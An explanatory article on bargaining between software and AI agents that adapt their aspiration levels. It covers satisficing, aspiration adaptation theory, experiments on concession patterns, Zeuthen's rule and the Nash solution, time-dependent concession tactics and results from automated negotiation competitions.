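# Bargaining between AI agents that adapt their aspirations over time

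## What do the agents bargain over, and what is an aspiration?

Bargaining is how parties that could all gain from a deal decide which deal to make. Economists and game theorists have studied it since the middle of the twentieth century, mostly among people, firms and states, but their models also apply to software that buys, sells or shares resources on somebody's behalf. In many of those models, as in ordinary haggling, both sides start by asking for too much and then lower their demands. How fast they lower them, how much they lose by waiting and what each side believes about the other largely determine whether they agree, how soon, and on what terms.

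Suppose two companies each leave their purchasing to a software agent. If the agents pool an order, the supplier will give a $10,000 discount that neither company would get alone. The agents only have to agree on how to split it. Each agent first asks for $9,000. The claims add up to $18,000, so there is no deal yet.

The 10 is the *surplus*, the total the parties gain by agreeing compared with not agreeing. If the talks fail, both companies buy at the ordinary price and gain nothing, so the *disagreement point*, the pair of payoffs when there is no deal, is 0 for each. An agent's *demand* is what it asks for at a given moment, and a *concession* is a reduction in that demand, so an agent that goes from 9 to 7 has conceded 2. Once the demands have come down to 6 and 4, they add up to 10 and the agents can sign. That outcome is *Pareto-efficient*, meaning that no other outcome would be better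 for one party without being worse for the other. So are 5–5 and 9–1, because efficiency doesn't depend on how fairly the surplus is divided. A split of 5 and 4 is inefficient because 1 goes unused, and no deal is worse because all 10 does.

Each agent also has a *reservation value*, the worst deal it would still accept. A company that cares only about money should accept anything better than nothing, so its reservation value equals its disagreement payoff. An agent's instructions can make the two differ. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) models buyers and sellers whose principals (the people or firms an agent acts for) impose limits such as a spending cap or a minimum estimated surplus. If both companies in the example told their agents to refuse anything under 6, no split of 10 would satisfy both, and they would lose the discount even though 5 each would have left both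 better off. In Xie's model, two agents under the same fairness rule can also miss a deal because each applies the rule to its own estimate of what the goods are worth.

### The aspiration level

An agent's *aspiration level* is the payoff it currently treats as good enough, and it revises this level with experience. If one of the purchasing agents regards 6 as good enough, its aspiration level is 6, even if it is asking for 9, expects to end up with 5, and would accept 2 as a last resort.

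An agent's aspiration, here 6, is easy to confuse with the point below which it would prefer no deal, here 2. Schneider's *Aspirations in Negotiation* (2004) gives the example of a homeowner who aspires to $300,000 but would sell for $150,000 if nobody offered more. *How, when and why do negotiators use reference points?* (2025), by Mann, Warsitzka and colleagues, describes the lower figure as the point where a negotiator is indifferent between closing the deal and breaking off, and notes that researchers generally take it to be the more rigid of the two. An offer of 4 is better than no deal, but an agent that aspires to 6 may turn it down and wait. If the other agent does the same, they lose time or the deal.

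A demand also does not have to match the aspiration behind it. Schneider points out that negotiators may well open above their aspirations, knowing that the first offer will come down. *Predicting the outcome of a two-party price negotiation*, a study of 192 simulated sales between experienced managers, calls the distance between the price a negotiator aspires to and the opening offer the "offer zone". The opening offers that buyer and seller intended to make accounted for more than 57% of the variance in the final result. This statistical association does not prove that the opening offers caused the result, but it is a good reason to measure demands and aspirations separately.

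The idea that people are guided by an aspiration level, instead of looking for the best option, owes most to the economist and political scientist Herbert Simon. His 1955 paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* argued that nobody facing a complicated choice has the information or computing power to rank every possible outcome. Instead, people sort outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory and take the first satisfactory one they find. Simon soon called this *satisficing*. When choices recur, it means keeping an action that meets the aspiration level and looking for another when it does not. The aspiration level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find, so a long run of failure eventually makes something acceptable. Simon added that a persistent searcher will look for new options before lowering its aspiration level. He called the principle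 vague and based it on everyday observation. The economist Reinhard Selten later built a formal theory of aspiration adaptation.

Simon's paper also shows why an aspiration is not a forecast. Its appendix works out that a house seller with full knowledge of the chances should set each day's lowest acceptable price equal to what the seller can expect to get by waiting. In an invented example, the seller must sell by the third day and gets one offer a day, equally likely to be $10,000, $14,000 or $18,000. On the third day the seller takes any offer, which is worth $14,000 on average, so on the second day the seller should refuse anything below $14,000. On the first day, waiting gives the seller a one-in-three chance of $18,000 the next day and otherwise an average of $14,000. The expected value of waiting is therefore about $15,300, which is the lowest price the seller should accept that day.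 The lowest acceptable price falls each day, and the probabilities determine the size of each fall.

Simon thought that real sellers mostly lack those probabilities. His ordinary seller sets a high acceptance price, watches the offers, and raises or lowers the price until an offer meets it. That price is an aspiration, whereas a seller who calculates the chances derives a reservation value from a forecast. The two sellers can look the same from outside, but the difference shows when the market changes in a way that past offers did not reveal. Blount and Neale (1994), in *The role of negotiator aspirations and settlement expectancies on bargaining outcomes*, similarly distinguish what negotiators aspire to from where they expect to settle.

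### Patience and priors

How long an agent should hold out depends on its *patience*, or discount factor δ. This is the fraction of a payoff's value that remains if the payoff arrives one round later. With δ = 0.9, a share of 5 is worth 4.5 after a delay of one round and 4.05 after two. With δ = 0.4, the same share is worth 0.8 after two rounds.

Whether holding out is sensible also depends on the opponent. The agent starts with a *prior*, the probabilities it gives, before the interaction, to different accounts of how the opponent will behave. A purchasing agent might give a probability of 0.8 to an opponent that will come down to 5 and 0.2 to one that will always insist on 9. It can then update these probabilities as it hears the opponent's demands. If a flexible opponent repeats its opening demand of 9 half the time, a second demand of 9 raises the probability of the inflexible opponent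 from 0.2 to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or one third.

### Two games

Splitting the discount is a *bargaining problem*, a situation with several Pareto-efficient outcomes that the parties rank differently. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Riché and colleagues, 2021) adds that each of these outcomes should be an equilibrium, meaning that neither party gains by changing its choice alone. For example, if one agent is certain to insist on 7, the other does best to ask for 3. Every whole-number split from 9–1 to 1–9 is efficient and, once both agents expect it, stable. Both agents want to reach one of these splits, but they disagree about which.

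When two equal companies divide a sum of money, a 5–5 split stands out, but often no outcome does. Suppose two companies must adopt a common contract template. Template A is worth 4 to the first company and 1 to the second, template B is worth 2 to each, and if they pick different templates both get 0. Template A gives the larger total (5 against 4), while template B gives more to the worse-off company (2 against 1). Tossing a coin between the templates gives expected payoffs of 3 and 1.5. Their product is 4.5, higher than the 4 that either template yields for certain, and maximising the product is another well-known rule for dividing gains. Stastny and colleagues make the general point that in lopsided games like this, each compromise can have a respectable principle behind it. Two reasonable agents who both want a deal can therefore still fail to reach one.

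The *prisoner's dilemma* poses a different difficulty. Two agents each choose, without seeing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect:

| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Agent 1 defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The first number in each cell is agent 1's payoff. Defecting gives an agent 1 more whatever the other does (3 instead of 2 against a cooperator, 1 instead of 0 against a defector). So in a single round, two agents that each look after their own payoff both defect and get 1, although they could have had 2 each. They have little to disagree about, since mutual cooperation is the one obvious compromise. (The outcome where one agent exploits the other, with payoffs of 3 and 0, is also technically Pareto-efficient, but the exploited agent could always secure 1 by defecting.) The problem is that each agent is tempted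 to defect even when the other cooperates. The template game doesn't have this problem, because neither company gains by switching alone once both use the same template.

### One negotiation or many rounds

Lowering an aspiration means something different when two agents exchange many offers over a single deal than when they play the same game repeatedly.

In a single negotiation, neither agent earns anything until one accepts an offer. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, set up negotiations of this kind between large language models. A buyer and a seller alternate offers for at most ten rounds, a discount factor shrinks the payoffs each round, and both sides get zero if time runs out. An agent that lowers its aspiration in this setting becomes willing to accept a smaller share of the single thing being bargained over, and the other side gets what it gives up. Until they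 reach a deal, the agent's only experience is of offers made and refused.

In repeated play every round pays. Karandikar, Mookherjee and colleagues (1998) study two satisficing players in games that include the prisoner's dilemma. A player changes its action only if the last payoff fell short of its aspiration, with a probability that depends on the shortfall, and the aspiration itself follows the payoffs the player has received. A simple rule for the updating is

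new aspiration = λ × old aspiration + (1 − λ) × latest payoff,

where λ, the *aspiration persistence*, lies between 0 and 1. Let an agent aspire to 3 and meet nothing but mutual defection, which pays 1. With λ = 0.5 its aspiration drops to 2, then 1.5, then 1.25. With λ = 0.9 it is still at about 2.46 after three rounds.

Nobody receives what this agent gives up. As its aspiration falls towards 1, the gap between its payoff and its aspiration shrinks, and the agent has less reason to try anything other than defection. Two agents that both adapt this way can settle for 1 each when they might have had 2. Lowering aspirations quickly brings a single negotiation closer to a deal, but in repeated play it can end the search for a better arrangement too early. The aspiration may also be closer to a forecast than it is in Simon's house sale. *Aspirations, Adaptive Learning and Cooperation in Repeated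 Games* (Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray, 1994) requires aspirations to be consistent with the average payoffs that play produces in the long run.

Players in a repeated game may never announce a demand. *Infra-Bayesian haggling*, a proposal from AI alignment theory, uses the word for the reward an agent could obtain if its current hypothesis about the other player were true. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent might defect every second round on the hypothesis that the other player will always cooperate. Its demand is then 2.5 a round, the average of 3 for defecting and 2 for cooperating. The other player would get 1, no more than it would get from permanent mutual defection. Repetition therefore allows a range of efficient compromises between 2.5–1 and 1–2.5, which makes the prisoner's dilemma somewhat like a bargaining problem.

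### Why the question arises for AI

Companies and consumers have begun to hand this kind of haggling to software. Liang and Xu mention Walmart's contracts with small suppliers and second-hand sales by individuals on a Chinese marketplace. Users can then partly configure traits that in a human negotiator would come from temperament. In Liang and Xu's experiments, patience is a number in the agent's instructions. It need not match how much delay hurts the firm, since a round of messages takes seconds while approvals and human review may take days. When they removed discounting from the instructions, the bargaining lasted longer. A firm can also write an opening demand into the instructions, or a schedule for lowering it. The other firm makes its own choices, and Stastny and colleagues address the case in which companies train their negotiating systems separately and the systems first meet after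 deployment.

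## How do people set and lower their aspirations?

Simon's account left open which aspiration a person lowers first when they have several. Heinz Sauermann and Reinhard Selten proposed an answer in a 1962 German paper on decision-making in firms, and Selten restated it more formally in 1998. Their *aspiration adaptation theory* concerns people who pursue several goals and have no formula for trading one against another. For example, a manager may want both profit and market share without knowing how much profit an extra point of market share is worth.

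### One goal at a time

Standard decision theory would merge the goals into a single number, a utility, and maximise it. Selten (2011), in *Reaching Good Decisions without Utility and Probability Judgements*, argued that people cannot do this properly, because even checking a large set of preferences for consistency takes more computation than a person can manage. Selten's decision maker has an ordered set of levels for each goal and chooses one level for each, but can find out which combinations are feasible only by trying them. An order of urgency determines which goal to raise first, and a *retreat* goal is the one to lower when the current combination is impossible.

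Take a buyer who wants a low price and quick delivery. The price ladder runs from $100 down to $85 in steps of $5, and the delivery ladder from four weeks down to one. Price is the more urgent goal and delivery time is the retreat goal. The buyer doesn't know it, but the supplier's limits are as follows:

| Price | Fastest delivery the supplier will accept |
|---|---|
| $100 | 1 week |
| $95 | 2 weeks |
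| $90 | 3 weeks |
| $85 | no deal |

Suppose the buyer starts with a modest goal of $100 and delivery in four weeks. That is feasible, so the buyer tries $95 and then $90, which also work. The supplier refuses $85. The buyer then asks for faster delivery and gets three weeks at $90, but cannot get two weeks at that price, or $85 with any delivery time. No single step up is possible, so the buyer stops searching and signs.

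Now suppose the buyer starts at $95 and one week, perhaps because last year's supplier offered those terms. That combination is impossible, so the buyer retreats on delivery to two weeks, which is possible. The buyer then tries $90 with two-week delivery, which is impossible, so the search stops at $95 and two weeks. If price had been the retreat goal, the same start would have led to $100 and one week.

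In each of the three results, the buyer could do better on one goal only by doing worse on the other, and the theory doesn't rank the results. The starting aspirations and the choice of retreat goal determine which result the buyer gets. Selten's decision maker explores a fixed feasible set, but in a negotiation the feasible set is whatever the other side will accept, which can change if the other side is also adapting.

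### Fixing the aspiration before the choice

One objection to a theory of this kind is that it can fit almost any behaviour. If a seller refuses $500 on Monday and takes $450 on Thursday, an observer can conclude that the aspiration fell. If the seller refuses the $450 too, the observer can conclude that it did not fall far enough. Both explanations infer the aspiration from the choice, so they cannot predict the choice. Experimenters therefore need to know the aspiration beforehand, either by asking the seller for it or by assigning one.

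Selten admitted that he and his colleagues long could not test the theory convincingly, because they had no experiment in which people could make their goals explicit. *Dealing with Dynamic Decision Problems when Knowledge of the Environment Is Limited*, by Selten, Pittnauer and Hohnisch, used a simulated monopoly to do this. Participants ran the company for 50 periods and earned more if its total profit was higher. They knew which variables affected which others and where effects were delayed, but not how large any effect was. The software let them choose goals such as current profit, product quality or brand awareness and enter an aspiration level for each. It then reported whether the combination was feasible and whether it could be improved. In a second experiment, participants ran a financial institution that could go bankrupt in a rare crisis. Participants used more than one goal in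 92% of periods in the monopoly experiment and 91% in the financial institution experiment.

Selten tested three predictions. When a person's aspirations are feasible and leave room for improvement, the person raises exactly one of them. When they are infeasible, the person lowers exactly one. When they are feasible but leave no room for improvement, the person carries out the plan and moves to the next period. To avoid rewarding vague predictions, Selten subtracted from the hit rate the share of all possible changes that would have counted as hits. By his account, the remaining success rate was high for an experimental study. This is decent support for the idea that people adjust one aspiration at a time, but weaker support for the rest of the theory, because none of the predictions specifies which aspiration the person will raise or lower.

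In *Experimental Results on the Process of Goal Formation and Aspiration Adaptation*, an earlier report on the monopoly task, Selten (2008) found that many participants reached a point where their aspirations barely moved for several periods, and that these participants tended to earn more. Some of them then departed from the theory and looked for a more profitable resting point. They seem to have noticed that a combination of aspirations can be poor even when no single step up from it is possible.

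In Selten's financial experiment, asking participants for their goals changed the behaviour the experimenters were trying to observe. A control group that chose investments without naming goals took on more and more risk as quiet periods went by, although it had learned nothing new about crises. Participants who had to state goals kept their risk steadier, which may be a good reason to have people write down their aspirations. Paying people for stated aspirations, which Güth (2008) reviews in *Prior-Free Optimality and Satisficing*, gives them a reason to take the question seriously, but asking can still change their behaviour.

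### Aspirations at the bargaining table

Selten's participants had nobody to bargain with, unlike those in the classic bargaining experiments that the psychologist Sidney Siegel and the economist Lawrence Fouraker published in 1960. One buyer and one seller had to agree on a quantity, which fixed their joint profit, and on a price, which divided it. Siegel and Fouraker set some of the aspirations themselves by letting a bargainer who reached a given profit go on to a more lucrative round. Bargainers with the higher target earned more.

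They also reported that pairs tended to settle on the quantity that was best for both together, even when each bargainer knew only his own profits. If so, aspirations alone could lead two poorly informed people to an efficient deal. But *Artifacts in the Siegel-Fouraker Study of Bargaining and Group Decision Making* argues that features of the experimental set-up severely limit any general conclusion, and that predicting an efficient quantity requires explicitly assuming that both sides know both sets of profits. The efficiency finding is therefore much less secure than the simpler one about targets.

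In Frankfurt, Reinhard Tietz and his colleagues studied wage bargaining inside a simulated economy called KRESKO. Before the talks, each side wrote down a series of aspiration levels, from the result it wanted to the point at which it would break off. These records make it possible to check whether the two sides lower their aspirations in step. This idea of balance recurs in later theory. *Aspiration Balancing Agreements* (2007) builds a formal account of it from bargaining experiments, and *Refining Raiffa* (2019) applies it to price negotiations, where a better-known model by Howard Raiffa derives a fair solution from the prices themselves.

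An invented wage dispute shows the difference. A union hopes for a raise of 8%, would be content with 5% (its middle level) and will strike below 3%. The employers hope for 2%, would be content with 4% and will break off above 7%. Any raise from 3% to 7% is possible, with a midpoint of 5%. At 5%, the union has reached its middle level but the employers have not. Between 4% and 5%, neither side has reached its middle level or its breaking point, so a settlement there is balanced in aspirations even though it is below the midpoint. The balance also depends on the levels each side sets, so a side can shift what counts as fair in its favour by choosing a more ambitious middle level.

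### What shrinking concessions signal

Bargainers rarely see each other's aspirations, so they guess from the offers how much further the other side will go. *Level-of-aspiration theory*, which grew out of Siegel and Fouraker's work, holds that people lower their aspirations when an opponent is tough and raise them when an opponent is generous. *Level-of-Aspiration Theory and Initial Stance in Bargaining* reports an experiment that varied the opponent's early concessions. People made larger initial concessions when the opponent's concessions shrank than when they stayed constant or grew.

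Tey, Schaerer and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Concession Patterns on Negotiations*, studied the same pattern in seven experiments with 2,311 participants. The people who made shrinking concessions gained, while the "distributive disadvantage" in the paper's subtitle fell on those who received them.

In one experiment described in INSEAD Knowledge's *Negotiators Should Decrease Concessions Across Rounds*, MBA students negotiated the rent of a flat with a programmed landlord who was asking $1,500. For some students, the landlord came down in equal steps, to $1,400, $1,300 and $1,200. For others, the steps shrank, with offers of $1,300, $1,225 and $1,200. Students in the first group replied to the $1,200 offer with $811 on average, and those in the second with $879.

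After three equal steps of $100, a tenant might expect the next offer to be $1,100 but cannot tell where the landlord will stop. Steps of $200, $75 and $25 shrink to roughly a third each time. If that continued, the landlord's remaining concessions would total about $12.50, which puts the lowest acceptable rent just under $1,190. A tenant who believes this has reason to fear that a very low offer will end the talks. The students seem to have taken the pattern as a rough warning. They clearly did not do the calculation, since even the second group offered over $300 less than that rent.

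The landlord's real limit may be far from $1,200. The shrinking concessions lower the tenant's aspiration whether or not the landlord is close to that limit. A landlord can therefore use them as a tactic, which makes them poor evidence of the real limit.

In a test with a second-hand laptop priced at $1,500, buyers' final offers depended on how quickly the seller's concessions shrank. The offers averaged $909 when the concessions were equal, $957 when they shrank slowly, $975 when they shrank at a moderate rate, and $937 when one very large concession was followed by tiny ones. The researchers think that shrinking concessions work only if buyers notice the pattern, but that a steep drop at the start makes the original price look like a bluff.

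The gap was much bigger in a third comparison. Recruiters raised a signing bonus from $20,000 to $23,000, either in steps of $2,000, $750 and $250 or all at once. Candidates who saw the steps then asked for $23,650 on average, and the others asked for $28,161. Some of that gap may come from the number of concessions rather than their shrinking size, because the second group saw only one concession. The figures in all three experiments are last offers, not signed deals, so they are better evidence about aspirations than about final shares.

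Few negotiators use the tactic. When the researchers asked 150 experienced professionals to plan four rounds of price cuts, 40% chose equal steps and only 6% chose shrinking ones. Remembering one's initial target is a simple defence against the tactic, since participants who kept theirs in mind did not lower their ambitions.

### The same habits in software

People who write software to search or negotiate for them seem to build these habits into it. In *Modeling Agents Based on Aspiration Adaptation Theory*, Rosenfeld and Kraus asked one group of people to solve a problem in words and a group of computer science students to solve it with a program. The problem was to buy a television. Prices across stores averaged $1,000, with a standard deviation of $200. Each visit cost $15 in lost wages, and the shopper could always return to an earlier store.

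The best strategy is to stop as soon as a store charges $789 or less. At that price, the expected saving from one more visit is exactly $15, and at any lower price it is smaller. The threshold stays at $789 however many stores the shopper has visited. In the house sale based on Simon's appendix, the seller was right to accept less as the deadline approached, because a refused offer was gone for good. The television shopper loses no offers by waiting, and so has no such reason to accept a higher price.

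Many people settled anyway, looking for a price below some figure and taking the cheapest they had seen if they had not found one after a set number of stores. Rosenfeld and Kraus count this as an instance of Selten's retreat. Five judges classified the strategies and, on average, put 27.6 of the 53 written ones (52%) and 29.2 of the 41 programs (71%) in this group. In a second task, setting price and quality for a monopoly, the judges found elements of the theory in 15 of 20 written strategies and about 42 of 57 programs. The paper's summary that "typically over 70%" of strategies fitted therefore overstates the result for the written television strategies.

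The judges classified the strategies after reading them, so their classifications are open to the objection about fitting a theory after the fact. One judge counted 27 monopoly programs that searched for a price and then set quality by a fixed rule, while another counted only 7. The judges agreed more closely on how many programs fitted the theory overall, with totals from 35 to 45.

The programs performed poorly on average, even though the students' grades depended on the results. In the television task, the programs spent about $830, when the optimum was about $790. In the monopoly task, they earned over 30% less than the optimum.

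Rosenfeld and Kraus also examined negotiations over a job contract with six issues and a tobacco treaty with five. In each offer, people typically asked for more on one issue and conceded on another, changing about 1.3 or 1.4 issues in each direction. Two expert negotiation programs, QO and KB, behaved similarly when they bargained with people. This pattern fits a theory in which goals change one at a time, but negotiators without aspirations would also produce it if they traded one issue for another.

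People's agreements with each other were worth about 20% less than the game-theoretic equilibrium in the job negotiation and 60% less in the treaty. But a program won't necessarily do better by playing the equilibrium strategy against people. Earlier programs that did so kept repeating the same offer, which frustrated their human partners, and the talks often ended without a deal.

QO was more like people than KB was in choosing which issues to move on, yet KB got better agreements. Rosenfeld and Kraus attributed this to QO being weak at compromising. It made 2.5 offers per session in the job negotiation, compared with 5.9 for KB and 7.0 for people. They concluded that a negotiating agent should model aspirations explicitly, estimate which issues matter most to its human partner and keep producing new offers. They did not build such an agent, or check whether the strategies that fitted Selten's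 theory earned more than those that did not.

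## What does the pace of concession decide in a single negotiation?

A negotiator that keeps producing new offers still has to know when to concede. Under a rule proposed by the Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen in 1930, the side less willing to risk a breakdown makes the next concession. Each side's willingness depends on how much it would lose by accepting the other's offer, compared with how much it would lose if the talks broke down. *Approaches to the Bargaining Problem Before and After the Theory of Games* (Harsanyi, 1956) discusses the rule alongside two rival theories. *A Zeuthen-Hicks Theory of Bargaining* (Bishop, 1964) recounts how Harsanyi restated the rule in modern utility terms and showed that it leads to the settlement the mathematician John Nash had derived in a quite different way.

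### Who should concede next?

When breakdown pays nothing, Zeuthen's measure of an agent's willingness to risk it is

(payoff from own offer − payoff from the other's offer) / payoff from own offer.

The two purchasing agents have a $10,000 discount to divide. Agent A asks for $9,000, which would leave $1,000 for B. Agent B asks for $7,000, which would leave $3,000 for A. A's willingness to risk breakdown is (9,000 − 3,000)/9,000, or 0.67, and B's is (7,000 − 1,000)/7,000, or 0.86. A concedes because its willingness is lower.

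*Monotonic Concession Protocols for Multilateral Negotiation* (Endriss, 2006) sets out Harsanyi's reason for using this fraction. Suppose A has one last chance to accept B's offer or insist on its own. Accepting gives A 3 for certain. Insisting gives A 9 if B gives in and nothing if B refuses, so insisting is better only if the probability of refusal is below two thirds. The fraction is therefore the largest risk of breakdown that an agent can sensibly run. Harsanyi needed further assumptions, including symmetry between the two sides, to derive the rule that the agent with the lower fraction concedes.

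Zeuthen's rule also requires a concession large enough that the other side has to concede next. A can do this by asking for 6. Its own figure is then (6 − 3)/6 = 0.50 and B's is (7 − 4)/7 = 0.43, so B must concede. If B now asks for 5, the figures are 0.17 for A and 0.20 for B, so A must concede again. If the agents deal only in whole thousands, A's only possible concession is to accept 5.

The product of the two agents' payoffs rises with each offer in this sequence, from 9 × 1 = 9 to 3 × 7 = 21, 6 × 4 = 24 and 5 × 5 = 25. A's figure is the lower one when 1 − 3/9 < 1 − 1/7, which means that 3/9 > 1/7. Multiplying both sides by 9 × 7 gives 3 × 7 > 9 × 1. So the agent with the lower figure is always the one whose offer has the lower product, and to pass the turn it has to make an offer whose product at least matches the other's. The process ends at the deal with the highest product of gains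 over the disagreement point, which is the *Nash bargaining solution*.

The solution is an equal split here only because each company values every additional thousand the same. Suppose B's company is short of cash, so that the first thousand matters far more to it than the tenth, and its payoff is the square root of the money it receives. The product of the two payoffs then peaks when A gets about 6.67 thousand and B about 3.33 thousand. B gets the smaller share because losing a modest but certain sum would hurt it more.

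### A protocol for taking turns

Zeuthen's rule needs a protocol that defines the moves agents can make. Jeffrey Rosenschein and Gilad Zlotkin supplied one for software agents, the *monotonic concession protocol*, in their 1994 book *Rules of Encounter*. *Bilateral Negotiation* (Endriss, 2006) traces its basic ideas to the 1950s.

Both agents make a proposal at the same time in every round. After the first round, each agent must either offer the other a better deal or repeat its last proposal. They reach a deal as soon as one agent's proposal gives the other at least as much as the other is asking for. If both repeat themselves in the same round, the talks end and both get the disagreement payoff. The talks must end eventually, because every further round requires a concession and the number of possible deals is finite.

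Two agents that follow Zeuthen's rule under this protocol reach the Nash solution, but they may have an incentive to break the rule at the last step. Suppose the discount is $11,000, again divisible only in whole thousands, and both agents are asking for $6,000. They are equally willing to risk breakdown, so under the rule both should concede. If both do, each has offered the other $6,000, and a coin toss decides who gets $6,000 and who gets $5,000, an average of $5,500. But an agent that does not concede while the other does gets $6,000 for certain. If neither concedes, both get nothing.

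Endriss notes that letting the agents randomise at the last step can fix this, but makes the outcome less efficient. In this example, each agent would concede with probability 10/11, and the talks would fail once in 121 times. A simpler protocol avoids the problem by having each agent submit only one proposal and choosing the one with the higher product of utilities. Each agent's best choice is then the deal it likes most among those with the highest product.

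When everybody's payoffs are known, gradual concession isn't needed to find the Nash solution. It is also unclear why an agent should follow Zeuthen's rule unless forced to. *Bargaining via Weber's law* (2024) objects that such schemes depend on an outside arbiter who makes the players take the required steps. An online marketplace could perhaps do this by building the steps into its software. Two companies that write their own agents don't have to follow them, and they seldom know each other's payoffs well enough to work out whose turn it is to concede.

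### Conceding by the clock

The model in *Negotiation Decision Functions for Autonomous Agents* (Faratin, Sierra and Jennings, 1998) grew out of a British Telecom project in which software agents for different departments and outside contractors bargained over the price, quality and timing of services. The agents kept their payoffs and deadlines private, so each chose its next offer from what it could observe, mainly the time left and the offers it had received.

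A *time-dependent* tactic fixes an opening offer, a reservation value and a deadline, and moves from the first to the second as the deadline approaches. In one version of the tactic, the share of the total concession that the agent has made by time t is

(t / deadline)^(1/β).

The number β sets the shape of the curve. When β is below 1, the agent hardly moves until the deadline is near. Researchers call this a *Boulware* tactic, after a General Electric executive known for making unions one offer and standing by it. When β is above 1, the agent gives up most of its ground early and counts as a *conceder*. With k = 1/β as the exponent, the curves look like this:

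| β | k | Concession made at half-time | With a tenth of the time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.1% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 25% | 81% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 90% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 71% | 95% |

An *imitative* tactic bases its concessions on the opponent's concessions rather than on time. In an example from *A Service-Oriented Negotiation Model between Autonomous Agents*, by Sierra, Faratin and Jennings, a buyer offers £10 and a seller asks for £25. When the buyer goes up to £12, a seller that copies the £2 comes down to £23. If the seller copied the percentage change instead, using the paper's formula for relative imitation, it would multiply £25 by 10/12 and ask for about £20.83, giving up more than £4 in return for £2. Faratin and colleagues saw this effect in their simulations. Buyers did better than sellers for no apparent reason, and much of the gap closed when the researchers removed the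 imitators.

Sierra and colleagues also proved that two agents bargaining over one issue with time-dependent tactics always reach a deal if they have the same deadline and some acceptable prices in common. This is because both agents reach their reservation values by the deadline, however slowly they concede at first. Two agents that imitate each other, though, can go on negotiating forever, each waiting for the other to concede.

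### Why both agents hold out

A guaranteed deal can still come late. Suppose each purchasing agent starts by asking for 9 and lowers its demand to 3 by time 10, so that at time t it asks for

9 − 6 × (t/10)^k.

The agents sign when their demands add up to 10. An agent with k = 1 lowers its demand steadily, while an agent with k = 2 makes most of its concessions late. Each unit of delay reduces the deal's value to both companies by 5% (δ = 0.95).

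If both agents lower their demands steadily, the demands add up to 18 − 12 × (t/10), which reaches 10 at t ≈ 6.7. Each agent gets 5, worth 5 × 0.95^6.67 ≈ 3.55 after the delay. If one agent holds out and the other concedes steadily, they agree when (t/10)² + t/10 = 4/3, at t ≈ 7.6. The agent that holds out gets 5.55 and the steady one gets 4.45. If both hold out, they agree at t ≈ 8.2 and again get 5 each.

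| Agent A | Agent B | Time of deal | Shares | Value after delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| steady | steady | 6.7 | 5 and 5 | 3.55 and 3.55 |
| holds out | steady | 7.6 | 5.55 and 4.45 | 3.76 and 3.02 |
| holds out | holds out | 8.2 | 5 and 5 | 3.29 and 3.29 |

Against an opponent that concedes steadily, an agent gets 3.76 by holding out and 3.55 by also conceding steadily. Against an opponent that holds out, it gets 3.29 by holding out too and 3.02 by conceding steadily. Holding out is better in both cases, but when both agents do it, each gets 3.29 instead of the 3.55 they would each get by conceding steadily. The choice of concession speed therefore makes dividing the discount a prisoner's dilemma, in which both agents lose through delay.

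When both agents use k = 2, one can still raise its payoff from 3.29 to about 3.45 by switching to k = 3 alone. If the other follows, both get 3.19. As the exponents keep rising, the deal moves closer to time 10, when an equal share is worth just under 3.

This depends on delay destroying fairly little of the deal's value. If each unit of time destroyed 20% of it, steady concession would be the better choice against either kind of opponent, because the extra share gained by waiting would no longer make up for the value lost. The comparison also assumes that each agent sticks to the concession curve it chose at the start, whereas a human negotiator might notice that the other side isn't conceding and change strategy.

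### When delay becomes breakdown

Both agents in the example plan to finish by time 10. If the supplier withdraws the discount without warning at time 8, two steady agents will already have signed, and so will a steady agent paired with one that holds out. Two agents that both hold out would not have signed until 8.2, so they get nothing.

The best choice now depends on the opponent. Holding out still yields more than a steady descent when the opponent descends steadily (3.76 versus 3.55), but it yields 0 when the opponent also holds out, while a steady descent yields 3.02. Each agent therefore does best when it alone holds out and worst when both do. If neither knows what the other has chosen, both can easily hold out and lose a deal that any other pair of schedules would have secured.

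A wrong estimate of the surplus has a similar effect. If the discount turns out to be worth 8 instead of 10, two steady agents need until t ≈ 8.3 for their demands to fit within it, so they too lose the deal when the supplier withdraws at time 8. If the discount is worth only 5, they never reach a deal, because neither agent's demand falls below 3, a floor that seemed modest when they expected to share 10. Setting a floor in advance as a sum of money is therefore risky unless the agent can revise it when it learns what the deal is worth.

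Faratin and colleagues had expected agents that concede late, called Boulware agents, to do best when there was plenty of time. They tested nine groups of tactics against one another in 200 randomly generated settings, each with one buyer and one seller negotiating a price. The Boulware agents got good prices when they reached a deal, but they reached far fewer deals than the rest. When failed negotiations counted as zero, agents that conceded at a roughly constant rate scored highest. The two sides could have different deadlines, so a late conceder may often have held out until after its opponent had left.

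With short deadlines, most tactics produced fewer deals, and the early conceders overtook the Boulware agents. Agents that conceded at a constant rate still did best. The imitators never ranked first, but they ranked fairly high with both short and long deadlines. Faratin and colleagues also penalized the agents for every message. With that penalty, the Boulware agents fell behind the early conceders even with long deadlines, because their negotiations took so many rounds.

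They attributed their failed prediction partly to the mix of tactics in the simulation. Their Boulware agents were extremely rigid, and somewhat less rigid versions did better. It is hard to identify a best speed of concession from results like these, because an agent's average result depends on which opponents it faces.

### What the competitions found

The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) has provided many more opponents since 2010. Research teams submit programs that negotiate with one another under a deadline, usually by alternating offers. Programs that concede late have done well, but they have generally also had some way to avoid ending without a deal.

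ChargingBoul, a program that came second for individual payoff in the 2022 negotiation league, concedes late by default. *ChargingBoul* (Shymanski, 2025) gives its default concession curve, which has an exponent of 10. On a scale where the best possible deal is worth 1, the program still aims for almost exactly 1 at half-time, about 0.83 with a tenth of the time left, and 0.5 only at the very end. The programs in the league met repeatedly, so ChargingBoul could estimate how late an opponent had conceded in one negotiation and concede equally late in the next. It averaged 0.724, which was 0.001 behind the winner.

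ChargingBoul lowers its floor from 0.5 to 0.3 just before time runs out if its opponent tends to concede late, but not if the opponent hardly concedes at all. Shymanski reasons that such hardliners succeed only by exploiting agents that give in, so a failed deal hurts them more than it hurts ChargingBoul. That makes sense in a tournament, where a rival's loss improves one's own rank, but a company that wants a discount gains nothing from the other company's loss.

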